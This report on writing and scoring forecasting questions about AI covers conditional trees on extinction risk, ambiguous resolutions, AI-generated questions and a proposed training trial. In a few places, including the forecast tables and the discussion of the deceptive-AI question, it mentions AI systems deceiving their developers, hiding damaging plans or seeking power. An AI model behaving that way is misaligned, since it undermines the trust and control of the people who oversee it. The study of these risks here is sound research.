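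The institute's staff turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions. Eight forecasters (seven official Superforecasters and one with a similar record) spent about a minute on each. All eight had been skeptics in the institute's adversarial collaboration on AI risk, so they had already thought about the subject at length. The staff used their quick answers, along with guesses about what experts would say, to choose a shorter list, and the forecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts who were worried about AI risk also answered a few questions each.

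For comparison, the forecasters rated ten questions chosen mainly for their popularity on Metaculus and Manifold. The table shows some of the average scores as percentages of the maximum.

| Question | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response does little good | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI locks many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
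| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI because it sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Biologists think small groups will be able to make an extinction-level pathogen | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| A leading company's AI behaves deceptively | 2030 | 0.98% | 0.85% |
| AI investment is high, and safety is hard and neglected | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
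| No AI is both human-level and demonstrably safe | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI matches human intelligence (from a platform) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| AI buys goods and services by itself on a large scale | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |
| A robot team succeeds at soccer (from a platform) | 2050–2070 | 0.02% | not asked |

Nine of the 13 new questions that the superforecasters rated scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = .025). For later deadlines they were eleven times as informative, but there were so few questions that this difference could more easily be due to chance (p = .10).

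### How much to trust "nine times"

One person accounts for most of the score of the top 2030 question, about AI locking people out of money or voting. This superforecaster gave extinction a 0.1% chance and the lockout a 0.5% chance, but would raise the extinction forecast to 10% if the lockout happened. Since 0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, half of the extinction risk this person saw came from scenarios with the lockout. The formula gives this person's forecasts a score of 25% of the maximum. The other seven forecasters' scores must have averaged about 0.5% of the maximum, and three of the seven wouldn't have changed their extinction forecast if the lockout happened.

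If we replace the question's score with that 0.5%, the average for the new 2030 questions falls from 1.2% to about 0.8%. They would still be roughly six times as informative as the popular ones, so the main result doesn't depend on one unusual opinion. The ranking of individual questions is much less reliable, because McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two of them.

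The design of the comparison also favors the new questions. The institute's staff wrote them to be informative about extinction and then discarded most of them, while the popular questions, including one about robot soccer, weren't written for that purpose and had only attracted a lot of users. To check their quick first round of scoring, the staff had kept two randomly chosen questions that scored poorly in it. In the longer survey these scored 0.02% and 0.26%, about as low as the popular questions. Interviewing experts evidently doesn't guarantee a good question, and much of the benefit may come from rating the questions afterwards.

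But the quick round wasn't very good for rating questions either. It eliminated the question about a million deaths, which got the highest score of all after staff restored it. Staff who knew the worried experts well also tried to guess which questions those experts would find informative. For the 2030 questions, their guesses were misleading. The experts' second-favorite question was about AI buying things by itself, one of the two kept at random from the bottom of the list.

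The superforecasters seemed to care most about visible harm, while the experts cared more about whether AI is capable and whether anyone can make it safe. This might reflect how each group thinks about AI, since skeptics tend to see safety as an ordinary technical problem that engineers will probably solve. It might also be noise, because only four to six experts rated each question. Because every superforecaster was a skeptic and every expert was worried, the study can't show whether the difference comes from their opinions or their professions.

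The interviews did turn up subjects that the platforms had neglected. Harm done by AI accounted for about 20% of the topic labels on the new questions, compared with 7% on 265 existing questions. Making AI safe accounted for about another 20%, compared with 12%. One of the researchers compared 31 of the experts' ideas about safety with the existing questions and judged that only two were already fully or mostly covered.

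This process took a lot of work. Besides the interviews and question writing, 13 questions at 20 minutes each take more than four hours per forecaster. The experts enjoyed suggesting questions but were much less keen to rate them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that each produce only one or two questions, and suggest that AI or a paid crowd could do some of the writing and filtering.

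### Several warnings at once

Questions that look informative on their own may overlap, so seven of the superforecasters also worked through every combination of four events: the lockout, the pathogens, the million deaths and the power-seeking AI. By then their average forecast of extinction was 0.94%. It would rise to about 10% if all four happened and fall to about 0.3% if none did.

So even after AI had killed a million people, locked millions more out of ordinary life and tried to seize power, these skeptics would on average be less worried than the experts already were, at 17%. The four events would change the skeptics' minds a great deal in relative terms, but the two groups would still disagree.

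Two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their overall forecasts since the main survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or thinking through the scenarios may have caused this. Many of the interviewed experts said the exercise had made them think in new ways. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends trees because thinking through scenarios can change a forecast. In its example, a forecast starts at 10%, but the probabilities given after considering one related event imply 13%. Nobody has shown that the revised forecasts are more accurate.

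### Do these questions move forecasts in practice?

The 2024 scores measure how much people expected to change their minds, while *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much market prices actually moved. The researchers gave eight AI models 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, along with some recent news about each. For each question, every model had to write a smaller one that would resolve within a particular 30-day period and affect the answer to the original. Another AI system then worked out whether and when the smaller question had resolved, and the researchers compared the original question's average market price in the 24 hours before that resolution with its average in the 24 hours after.

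They scored each price change with the divergence D. Nobody can observe both branches of a question, but this doesn't matter over a large sample. In the example of the law, a forecaster who follows her tree would update by 0.222 bits a fifth of the time and by 0.024 bits the rest of the time, and her average update is the VOI.

Better models wrote more informative questions, with a correlation of 0.90 between their question scores and other measures of their ability. Questions from the higher-scoring models also helped outside forecasters predict the final outcome. However, even the strongest models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did only slightly better than a baseline that used random moments. Prices move all the time, and they moved only a little more at the moments the models' questions picked out.

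This test is harsh on questions about events that traders saw coming. If traders could already see in March that a law would pass in April, the price would move in March, and the vote itself would look uninformative. The result still suggests that organisers can't simply trust an AI model's list of important questions. AI did better in an earlier contest. At a forecasting conference in 2023, half of the people in a session wrote smaller questions about topics such as the share of marriages in 2050 that will be same-sex. The other half rated these questions without knowing that some in the mix came from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5. According to *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, the raters found the model's questions more informative on average. But the contest was very small, and the scores came from the raters' own guesses about how much the answers would change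 their minds.

### Would a warning shot make extinction more likely?

The experts in the 2024 study thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if AI prevented many people from accessing money or voting by 2030 than if it didn't. Will Aldred, who read the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of the study, found this surprising because a frightening but survivable incident might persuade governments and companies to take the danger seriously and reduce it. He added that the most dangerous AI systems might be good at giving no warning.

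The institute cautioned against reading too much into the number, because only a handful of experts had answered the question. It also suggested that losing access to money or voting might provoke little reaction, or might be especially hard to recover from. In the adversarial collaboration, many of the same experts had considered incidents that killed large numbers of people and said such incidents would make them less worried, mostly for Aldred's reason.

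Both sides could be right, because an event can be a sign of danger and still reduce it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that advanced AI is dangerous by nature, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 50%, and that otherwise there is no risk. A warning shot has a 40% chance if AI is dangerous and a 5% chance if it is safe. Suppose also that a warning shot frightens governments into cutting the risk from 50% to 25%.

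A warning shot then happens 12% of the time (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.05), and AI is dangerous in two-thirds of those cases. The chance of catastrophe is 17% after a warning shot (two-thirds of 25%) and 7% without one. Anyone who sees a warning shot should therefore become more worried, even though the warning shot has made the world safer.

A conditional forecast therefore can't show by itself whether an event would do good or harm. For example, the superforecasters thought extinction would be slightly less likely if no AI was both human-level and demonstrably safe by 2070. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters imagined a world with no human-level AI at all. They presumably didn't mean that failing to make AI safe would protect anyone.

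For policy decisions, Karger and colleagues instead propose asking what would happen if a government adopted a policy immediately. In their example, a carbon tax could look useless in ordinary conditional forecasts because governments might adopt it only after Florida was under water. Asking about immediate adoption removes that problem. But governments almost never act immediately, so such questions will almost never resolve, and learners would get no feedback.

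### Conditional pairs on Metaculus

Since February 2023, Metaculus has offered a simple form of conditional tree called a conditional pair. It links two existing yes-or-no questions, a "parent" and a "child", and people forecast the child twice, once assuming the parent resolves yes and once assuming it resolves no. In the example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), the parent was whether Microsoft's Bing search engine would reach 5% of the market by March 2024, and the child was whether the value of Google's owner, Alphabet, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. The community gave Alphabet a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion if Bing reached 5% and a 44% chance if it didn't.

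Two people could agree about Bing and about Alphabet but disagree about how they are connected. The pair reveals that disagreement but doesn't explain the connection. Metaculus tells question writers that the parent may cause the child or that something else may drive both. A forecaster might have expected Bing to take Google's customers, or expected AI chatbots to help Bing and hurt Google.

Metaculus scores only the forecast whose assumption came true and annuls the other. If the parent question is whether it will rain today and it does rain, Metaculus annuls the forecast for a dry day. Once the child question resolves, Metaculus scores the forecast for a rainy day like any yes-or-no question.

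Metaculus now accepts a numerical child question, so people can forecast, for example, next year's best benchmark score with and without a new model. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023) was a tournament with about 60 conditional questions planned, one a week until the end of 2024. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series based on the institute's study, pairs the extinction question with four of the most informative events.

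Metaculus does not seem to have published an analysis of the conditional forecasts' accuracy. McCaslin and colleagues say there is little experimental evidence on how best to ask for such forecasts or on whether people are good at them. Their superforecasters often first gave probabilities that were inconsistent with each other. If someone gives a 20% chance to an event and a 10% chance of extinction if it happens, the overall chance of extinction must be at least 2%, but forecasters would give a lower figure. The institute checked the arithmetic in its survey and asked them to try again.

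### Trees as practice

That arithmetic check takes little effort, gives immediate feedback, and works on any subject. Feedback on whether the forecasts were right is much harder to get.

One reason is that half of every tree goes untested. Suppose the law on dangerous AI models doesn't pass and the government doesn't take over a company. The forecaster's 5%, which assumed the law wouldn't pass, gets an excellent Brier score of 0.0025. Her 30%, which assumed it would, gets no score, and even a 95% would have gone unscored. If the parent questions in a practice set have a 20% chance of a yes on average, a learner needs about 400 pairs to get 80 scores on forecasts that assume a yes, which is roughly enough to notice a ten-point error in calibration.

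With a long-range tree, people will also have to wait a long time for answers. The experts found questions for 2050 and 2070 far more informative (an average score of 5.9%) than those for 2030 (0.63%), and their favorite question won't resolve until 2070.

Both problems are smaller if the outcome resolves soon. In the earlier example of a benchmark score that depends on whether a new model comes out in time, the release question scores 17% of the maximum, well above the superforecasters' average for any question about extinction. Within a year, 40 such pairs, with parent probabilities close to 50%, would give a learner 40 scores on the parents and about 20 on each branch. McCaslin and colleagues also recommend trying trees on subjects that resolve sooner, though their aim is to test the method. The institute has already run an experiment with baseball games.

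Learners could also swap trees. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that people who disagree should put their own probabilities on each other's trees, since one person may think two questions are nearly the same while another thinks both are essential. In a class, this would show learners which events their classmates watch that they hadn't considered. If the trees cover the coming months, the class can later see whose events were more useful.

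Whatever the deadline, organisers have to check whether events have already answered a question. The 2024 study's question about deceptive AI can resolve yes in three ways. An official inquiry could find that a leading company's AI may have deceived its developers, a panel could find that an AI hid a plan that caused at least $10,000 of damage, or a leading company could report that one of its best models had behaved deceptively. AI companies now discuss such behavior in their own safety reports, so the answer may already be yes. On average, the superforecasters had said that a yes would roughly triple their forecast of extinction, but they were probably imagining something more alarming than a disclosure in a safety report. When a question could easily resolve yes, people should consider how that would happen before they say how much a yes would change their minds.

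AI has probably passed the programming test in Karger and colleagues' tree too. In 2022 they gave AI a 50% chance of scoring above 70% on APPS by 2030. By the end of 2025, AI had already reached 80.9% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It matters little now whether anyone has an official APPS score above 70%, because hardly anyone doubts that AI can program. If we count the test as passed, the tree, taken literally, implies a 45% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a year by 2045. Its numbers were only an illustration, but a forecaster who believed them in 2022 and finds 45% absurd today has learned something about the link between programming and growth, nearly twenty years before the growth question resolves.

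## What goes wrong when an AI question resolves ambiguously?

A forecaster can learn from a resolved question only if the answer matches what happened. Sometimes the rules don't quite fit the facts, so the organiser has to choose how to interpret the rules, and some people get a bad score for a good forecast.

### The effect of a few wrong answers

Suppose a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so 90% of the events she calls 90% likely do happen. If the organiser resolves one question in ten incorrectly, at random, those events will appear to happen only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). She will look overconfident, and her expected Brier score on these forecasts will worsen from 0.09 to about 0.15.

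She can recover a little of the loss by saying 82% whenever she believes 90%. In general, if the organiser gets a share e of the answers wrong, events with a true probability of p seem to happen with probability

p + e(1 − 2p)

Wrong resolutions move the apparent probability of every event toward 50%. If one answer in ten is wrong, events with a 10% chance seem to happen 18% of the time. A forecaster who adjusts to this has learned to predict the resolver's mistakes as well as the events, and her forecasts will be less accurate on any platform with fewer mistakes.

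Incorrect resolutions also slow learning. If one question in ten is resolved incorrectly, true rates of 70% and 60% look like 66% and 58%, and telling them apart takes about 130 questions instead of about 80.

Resolution errors may also be biased in one direction. An organiser who requires an official announcement will sometimes resolve a question as "no" when the true answer is "yes", but will hardly ever do the reverse. People who practise on such questions will learn to underestimate AI, as forecasters already tend to do on benchmarks.

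Often two careful people understand the question differently, and neither has made a clear mistake. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If both readings are reasonable, one person will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own, and the crowd's forecast will blend answers to two different questions. One regular user guessed that a third of the AI questions on Metaculus, and two-thirds of those on Manifold, were unclear enough to move their own forecast by more than ten percentage points. The following cases show how easily this ambiguity arises.

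### Could the model use a calculator?

In August 2023, soon after Steinhardt's second round of MATH forecasts closed, a paper reported that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code scored 84.3%. The record without running code was 69.6%.

Someone who had helped collect the benchmark's human scores said the new result didn't count, because the human contestants had worked without calculators. A short script can solve many contest problems by trying a thousand possible answers, which takes little mathematical skill. The person who objected had posted the restriction in a comment on Metaculus in early 2022, but another participant found nothing in the question's text that ruled out calculators. A third participant thought the ban made little sense, since a model could in principle contain a calculator.

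The dispute came too late to affect the 2023 result, but it mattered for 2024. Steinhardt and the tournament experts had both forecast about 80% for that year. If code was allowed, both forecasts were already too low with ten months left; otherwise they might still have been right.

Adding the sentence "The model may not run code or use a calculator" to the resolution criteria would have prevented this ambiguity. A second question could have allowed both, letting forecasters compare the answers to see how much the tools helped.

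### Which human-level AI?

The table compares some of the requirements in two popular Metaculus questions about when human-level AI will arrive. The requirements for general AI come from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy made in March 2026, and the forecasts are from Metaculus later that year.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass for human in a test like the one for the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Pass for human for two hours, with text, images and audio, while judges try to unmask it |
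| Exams | Reach the top quarter on SAT mathematics, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Average at least 90% on MMLU |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* | Assemble a model Ferrari from instructions |
| Median forecast | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The two medians are more than three years apart, and much of the difference presumably comes from the definitions. In a separate question on how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will appear, the median answer is 28 months. Counting from September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, that would be January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Different people answered each question and medians don't add up exactly, but it is odd for forecasts to put superintelligence before general AI, whose definition includes being able to build a toy car.

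A single requirement can decide when a question resolves. The second question would stay open until a robot assembles the Ferrari, even if an AI system could already do every office job. The SAT rule, by contrast, is hard to check because AI companies rarely publish their training data. Outsiders can't count the exams in it, so a strict organiser might never accept a pass that a lenient one might have accepted long ago.

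People also quote these forecasts without their resolution criteria. One report stated that Metaculus forecasters expected AI to be better than humans at all relevant tasks in 2042, although the question's criteria didn't require that. Forecasters themselves may answer the question's title instead of its criteria. At least eleven more Metaculus questions start with "Five years after AGI", so any confusion about what AGI means also affects forecasts of poverty, population and economic growth.

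Asking about each requirement separately would let a forecaster who was wrong about robots still learn that she was right about exams. A requirement that the test be written after the model finished training would also be easier to check than a limit on how many old exams the model had seen.

### Calculations per dollar

Metaculus' *What will be the lowest tabulated cost of a teraflop* (2018) asked about the price of a trillion calculations per second, and 47 people answered. Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous", so none of them got a score. At that time Metaculus used the same label for unclear facts and unclear questions, so we can't tell from the label which was the problem. But measuring this price involves many difficulties besides the counting problems that Sempere described.

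Even the abbreviation is confusing, because "FLOPS" usually means calculations per second, while "FLOPs" means a number of calculations. A chip that costs $30,000 and does 10¹⁵ calculations a second would offer about 3.3 × 10¹⁰ calculations per second per dollar. Over three years of constant use, that comes to about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ calculations per dollar, and over five years about 5.3 × 10¹⁸.

The price is just as ambiguous. Rose Hadshar compared the persuasion tournament's forecasts for a "widely-used processor" with the computing costs in a model by Ajeya Cotra. Cotra started from the rental price of one chip, but noted that big companies pay a third to a half as much. She also thought that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, could roughly double the number of calculations. Together, those two choices change the answer about fivefold, which equals nearly six years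 of progress if performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years.

A draft question in *Long list of AI questions* asks how many calculations per second per dollar "NVIDIA's latest and most advanced chip" will offer in 2025. The wording leaves several choices open, including which chip to use if the latest is not the most advanced.

AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* dealt with part of the problem by tracking several kinds of calculation separately. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* instead multiplies calculations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers gets the same result for both. Epoch AI uses the purchase price of the card without the server, and estimates that price because most of these chips have no single list price.

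A question writer could adopt Epoch AI's measure, list the chips that count, and specify that the question will resolve using the method in place on the day it opened. Forecasters would then all be forecasting the same number, even if they disagreed with Epoch AI's choices.

### A paper that AI could publish

In January 2026, Cotra estimated about a 20% chance that by the end of the year AI would write, from scratch, a paper that could get into a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had verified them. Cotra announced that AI had beaten her forecast.

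Several people objected that AI still couldn't explain its research well enough to write the paper. In her review on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra accepted that this made the result ambiguous, but she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics and considered the forecast "beaten in spirit". Her Brier score would be 0.64 if the question resolved yes and 0.04 if it resolved no, so the lesson she should draw depends on whether "write a paper" covers the writing as well as the mathematics.

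Two separate questions would have distinguished the skills. One is whether AI will find a proof that a named panel considers good enough for one of five listed journals. The other is whether one of those journals will accept a paper whose text AI wrote without human editing. Someone also has to judge whether a paper "could get published", because the phrase covers papers that nobody has submitted. Waiting for an actual acceptance removes the need for a judge but delays resolution until the journal decides.

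Another of her ten forecasts was about AI organising a child's birthday party. She used two AI models to help with the scoring. One model's answer was that this had probably happened without anyone documenting it, and the other's was that it probably hadn't happened. She marked the forecast as unclear. Requiring a public, documented example would have settled how to score it, but would also have changed the forecast.

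### When 23% was not a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute originally reported that the average expert on its panel saw a 23% chance that AI in 2030 would look most like "rapid", one of three progress scenarios. But the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. A footnote described a third quantity, the probability that the panel would choose "rapid".

A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the problem, and titotal, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, worked through the consequences. The table, adapted from titotal's example, shows how an expert who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress might answer each question.

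| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 90% likely if progress is rapid, 20% if not | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 85% of members if progress is rapid, 20% if not | 35% |

The last answer is best because the institute scores squared errors. If it scored absolute errors, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case.

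An expert who expected the same shares (85% and 20%) and answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 5% chance. But nobody can correct the published figure this way, because nobody knows how each expert read the question. One respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, admitted that he had misread it. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what it was asking for.

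The institute corrected its report. Ezra Karger defended asking about the panel because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, while anyone can count the panel's votes. Asking about the panel also keeps one stubborn expert's opinion from deciding the answer. He added that the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that the error didn't undermine the rest of the report. But titotal pointed out that an answer of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress has an even chance of happening, or from someone who thinks the panel will choose at random.

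The suggested replacement first asks for the expert's own probability of each scenario, then asks how the panel will vote, overall or in each scenario. Only the forecasts of the panel's vote can be scored, but the expert's own probabilities show what the expert believes about AI.

Bouchard also thought the "slow" scenario was already ambitious. It included household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, while the median forecast on Metaculus for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. Experts who expected less progress than the slow scenario still had to divide their answer among the three scenarios. A fourth option, "less progress than any of these", would have let them report that view.

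### Repairs and what they cost

Stricter wording solves many of these problems. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?", where "expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and a few more words would specify which. But every extra rule makes a question longer, and the panel's experience suggests that people lose track of long questions.

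*Types of specification problems in forecasting* points out that a longer deadline leaves more time for the world to change in ways the question writer didn't foresee, or for the source needed to resolve the question to disappear. Metaculus tries to replace a missing source with an equivalent one, unless the question forbids it. It may also clarify the rules of an open question, preferably early, because a later change can ruin forecasts made in good faith.

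Asking several versions of a question side by side shows how much the definition matters. But it takes more of the forecasters' time, and if the versions usually resolve the same way, the extra scores add little information about skill.

Named judges can handle cases that the rules didn't anticipate. In 2019 the forecasting project Parallel Forecast launched the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of volunteer AI researchers. Its founders gave the example of someone in 2000 forecasting that by 2020 an AI system would teach itself to play the board game Othello better than any human. By 2020 the technology could very plausibly have done this, but nobody had built the system. In such a case, the council could judge whether an attempt would have worked. It could also compare results on different benchmarks if researchers abandoned the one in the question.

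If each of five judges has an independent 80% chance of reaching the right answer, their majority will be right 94% of the time. But judges who share a misunderstanding will be wrong together, and a forecaster has to predict what they will think. The council's founders wanted judges whose opinions would be harder to forecast than the event, so that people would concentrate on the event. Judges can also become unavailable. Metaculus appoints individuals or groups to resolve some of its most important questions and reserves the right to replace them.

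When an event partly happens, an organiser can resolve the question to a probability, as *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends for Manifold. If a judge decided that AI had done 70% of what Cotra described, her 20% forecast would score (0.2 − 0.7)² = 0.25. This is less harsh than an arbitrary yes or no, but judging that AI has done 70% of a paper is subjective.

The last resort is to give no score. Since April 2023, Metaculus has distinguished between "Ambiguous", for questions where the facts are unclear, and "Annulled", for questions that are themselves unclear even though the facts are known. According to Bosse and colleagues, about 8% of Metaculus questions have been annulled. That figure covers all subjects, and there seems to be no published rate for AI questions alone.

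Annulment protects people from unfair scores, but it wastes their work. On Metaculus, 185 people forecast when an AI program would be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts, and they got no result because the question was annulled. A reader of Astral Codex Ten was especially disappointed that a 2025 question about an AI placing a Starbucks order was also annulled. Annulled questions are also probably not a random sample. An event that nobody foresaw is more likely to fall outside a question's resolution criteria, so learners may lose feedback on the surprises they most need to study.

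The possibility of annulment can also distort forecasts. Suppose a question can resolve yes if the event happens, but the organiser will annul it if there is no proof either way. Someone who forecasts 100% then gets either a perfect score or no score, whatever they believe. Metaculus therefore wants every question to have a clear way to resolve no.

### Precision and relevance

The council's founders also described how making an important question more precise can leave it slow to resolve or less informative. "Will there be a slow take-off?" is about whether AI will transform the world gradually, but it is too vague to score. A better version asks whether the world economy will double over four years before it first doubles in one year. That is precise and still important, but the answer may be decades away. A third version asks whether by the end of 2020 someone will match AlphaStar, an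 AI system that plays the video game StarCraft II, using less than $10,000 of computing. People could forecast that and soon find out how they did, but they would learn little about the take-off.

A precisely worded question can also resolve in a way its writer didn't intend. A bailout of General Motors might count toward a question about whether a government will nationalize an "AI lab", because the company has worked on self-driving cars. Excluding that case requires another rule, and other cases may require more. In the LessWrong discussion *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, one participant observed that Metaculus questions sometimes resolve against the plain answer because of a technicality. They thought Manifold's questions were far too vague, but warned that many people wouldn't bother to write questions if every one had to meet Metaculus's standard.

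For practice, a somewhat less relevant question with a reliable answer is usually better, because learners need to know whether they were right. The exception is when making the question precise changes the skill it exercises. A forecaster who spends an hour working out who will enter a neglected contest, or what counts as an AI lab, is practising a different skill from judging AI progress.

### Questions that AI systems write

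If careful questions take too long to write, AI could write them. In a January 2026 study, Bosse and colleagues gave AI agents 2,500 texts, mostly news articles but also some forecasts of company revenue. The agents searched the web and proposed 14,073 rough questions, and other agents added precise criteria. Still others rated the results and kept a question only if its quality and clarity were both "great" and it was "very certainly" possible to resolve. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions remained, about one in nine.

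Three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro resolved each question, and an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 decided the 131 on which they disagreed. A human expert then checked 100 questions chosen at random. Three needed to be annulled, and the system had annulled one of them. It had also wrongly resolved one question as yes and another as no.

To allow for the small sample, the researchers applied the standard correction of adding one imaginary case of each kind. That gives an annulment rate of (3 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 3.9%, with a plausible range of 1.1% to 8.4%. The error rate for resolutions, including missed annulments, is 4.9%, with a range of 1.6% to 9.8%. Two reversed answers in a hundred would do learners little harm, since events with a 90% chance would still seem to happen 88% of the time.

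The missed annulments are more worrying. At a rate of 3.9%, about 58 of the 1,499 questions deserved annulment, but the system annulled five. The Gemini agents wouldn't have annulled any, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the rules allowed the source. The agents also struggled to establish that something obscure had not happened. They wrongly resolved a question about additions to a US sanctions list because a lack of news reports didn't settle it, and someone had to search the list itself.

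Comparing the 3.9% with Metaculus's 8% is unfair to Metaculus, because the AI system's questions all resolved within about three months, while many on Metaculus stay open for years and have more time to go wrong. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the AI-written questions rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and another 17% as trivial or uninteresting. Bosse and colleagues work for FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting tools.

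Good Judgment has the opposite commercial interest, since it employs people to write questions. In *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions* (2025), Ryan Adler acknowledges that he writes questions for a living. He and a colleague asked four AI systems for questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. ChatGPT tended to write questions about action by the United Nations, where Russia has a veto. Gemini's questions relied on exact casualty counts being available. Claude set a 50% threshold for sanctions without explaining how to measure them, and Grok often wrote questions that nobody could resolve until long after the war. Adler gives examples of these mistakes but doesn't count how often they occurred. He expects the systems to improve.

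Adler's criticism is compatible with the low annulment rate because he was judging what the systems wrote in response to a prompt, while Bosse and colleagues discarded eight of every nine drafts. They also found that without web research, models wrote plausible but useless questions, such as whether a space mission would launch by the end of 2025 when its organisers had already moved it to 2026.

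Other projects rely on heavy filtering too. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) started with 1,000 model-written test questions and dropped 15% because a second model with web access couldn't reliably answer them. Date checks and manual review left 302. *FutureWorld* (2026) removes a question if a model finds its outcome impossible to verify, unimportant or unsafe to publish. To save money, this model doesn't search the web, so it could miss that a launch had already been postponed.

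AI was not one of the twelve main topics among the 1,499 questions. Many questions were about things like bond yields, hurricanes and corn stocks, for which an official body publishes a number. The low error rates may not hold for questions about whether a model behaved deceptively or whether a mathematician's help was substantial.

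## How could a question set be built, and its effect on skill tested?

Nobody seems to have tested whether practising on one set of AI questions makes people better at forecasting others. The test described below is a proposal, and its numbers are only a starting point.

### Six families of questions

The set has 120 questions, 20 in each of six families. People in the AI practice group work through four families and don't see the other two until the final test.

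| Family | Example | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Best score on a named benchmark at the end of next month | Practice |
| Model releases | Days until a named company's next major model | Practice |
| Adoption | Share of firms using AI in the next round of an official survey | Practice |
| Incidents | Number of cases a named incident database adds this quarter | Practice |
| Compute and spending | Four named companies' capital spending next quarter | Test |
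| Regulation | Whether a named bill becomes law by a given date | Test |

Questions about compute and spending test near transfer, because these numbers often follow a growth trend, as benchmark scores do. Questions about regulation test far transfer, because their answers depend on legislatures and courts, which rarely appear in the practice questions. Organisers should publish this choice before the trial starts so that they can't relabel the question families to suit the results.

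Practice lasts eight months, with ten new questions a month. About half resolve within a month, so people get feedback early. The rest take three to eight months, long enough for people to see how always forecasting no change hurts their accuracy.

Most questions need a numerical answer, because a yes-or-no threshold can be passed well before the deadline. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the total had reached $100 billion by July. A question about whether it would pass $90 billion would have been useless for the last five months of the year, while forecasters who gave a range could still find out how far off they were.

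For each numeric question, people give their 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. If someone gives the value x for percentile q and the result is y, the penalty is

q(y − x) if the result is higher, and (1 − q)(x − y) if it is lower.

If a forecaster's 90th percentile for a company's revenue is $120 billion, the penalty is 0.9 × 20 = 18 points when the result is $140 billion, but only 0.1 × 20 = 2 points when it is $100 billion. The forecaster therefore does best by choosing the value they think the result has a 10% chance of exceeding. For quantities that grow by multiplying, organisers should measure the distance between forecast and result in doublings, so that forecasting $50 billion when the answer is $100 billion gets the same penalty as forecasting $100 billion when the answer is $200 billion.

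Some popular measures are too noisy to use. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the year-end value of METR's measure of task length, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. Soon afterwards, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but she explained on Planned Obsolescence that the 95% range for that estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours. With so much measurement error, the year-end figure would be little help in judging how good her range was.

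People also write a few lines with each forecast, giving the latest value they found, what the recent trend implies, and why their forecast departs from it. When the question resolves, they reread these notes to check whether they used an old number, misread the resolution criteria or had a bad reason for departing from the trend. They should review a month's questions together, because someone who gave 20% to an event that happened may have made no mistake, but probably did if this happened five times in a month.

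### Three groups and two simple rules

Organisers recruit 300 people, give them all the same short lesson and a baseline test, and randomly assign them to one of three groups:

1. AI practice, with the 80 questions from the four practice families.
2. General practice, with 80 questions on other subjects, the same schedule and the same reviews.
3. No practice.

An automated system like that of Bosse and colleagues could supply the general questions cheaply. Everyone gets the same lesson because the Good Judgment Project's trials already tested lessons, and this trial tests the effect of practice.

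All three groups then answer the 40 test questions on the same days. Everyone gets the same page of facts for each question, with the latest value and its history. Without that page, the AI group might score higher because its members had spent eight months reading AI news. If the AI group still beats the general group, its members learned something specific to AI that carried over to the test. If both practice groups beat the third group by the same amount, they probably learned general habits, such as checking how often something has happened before.

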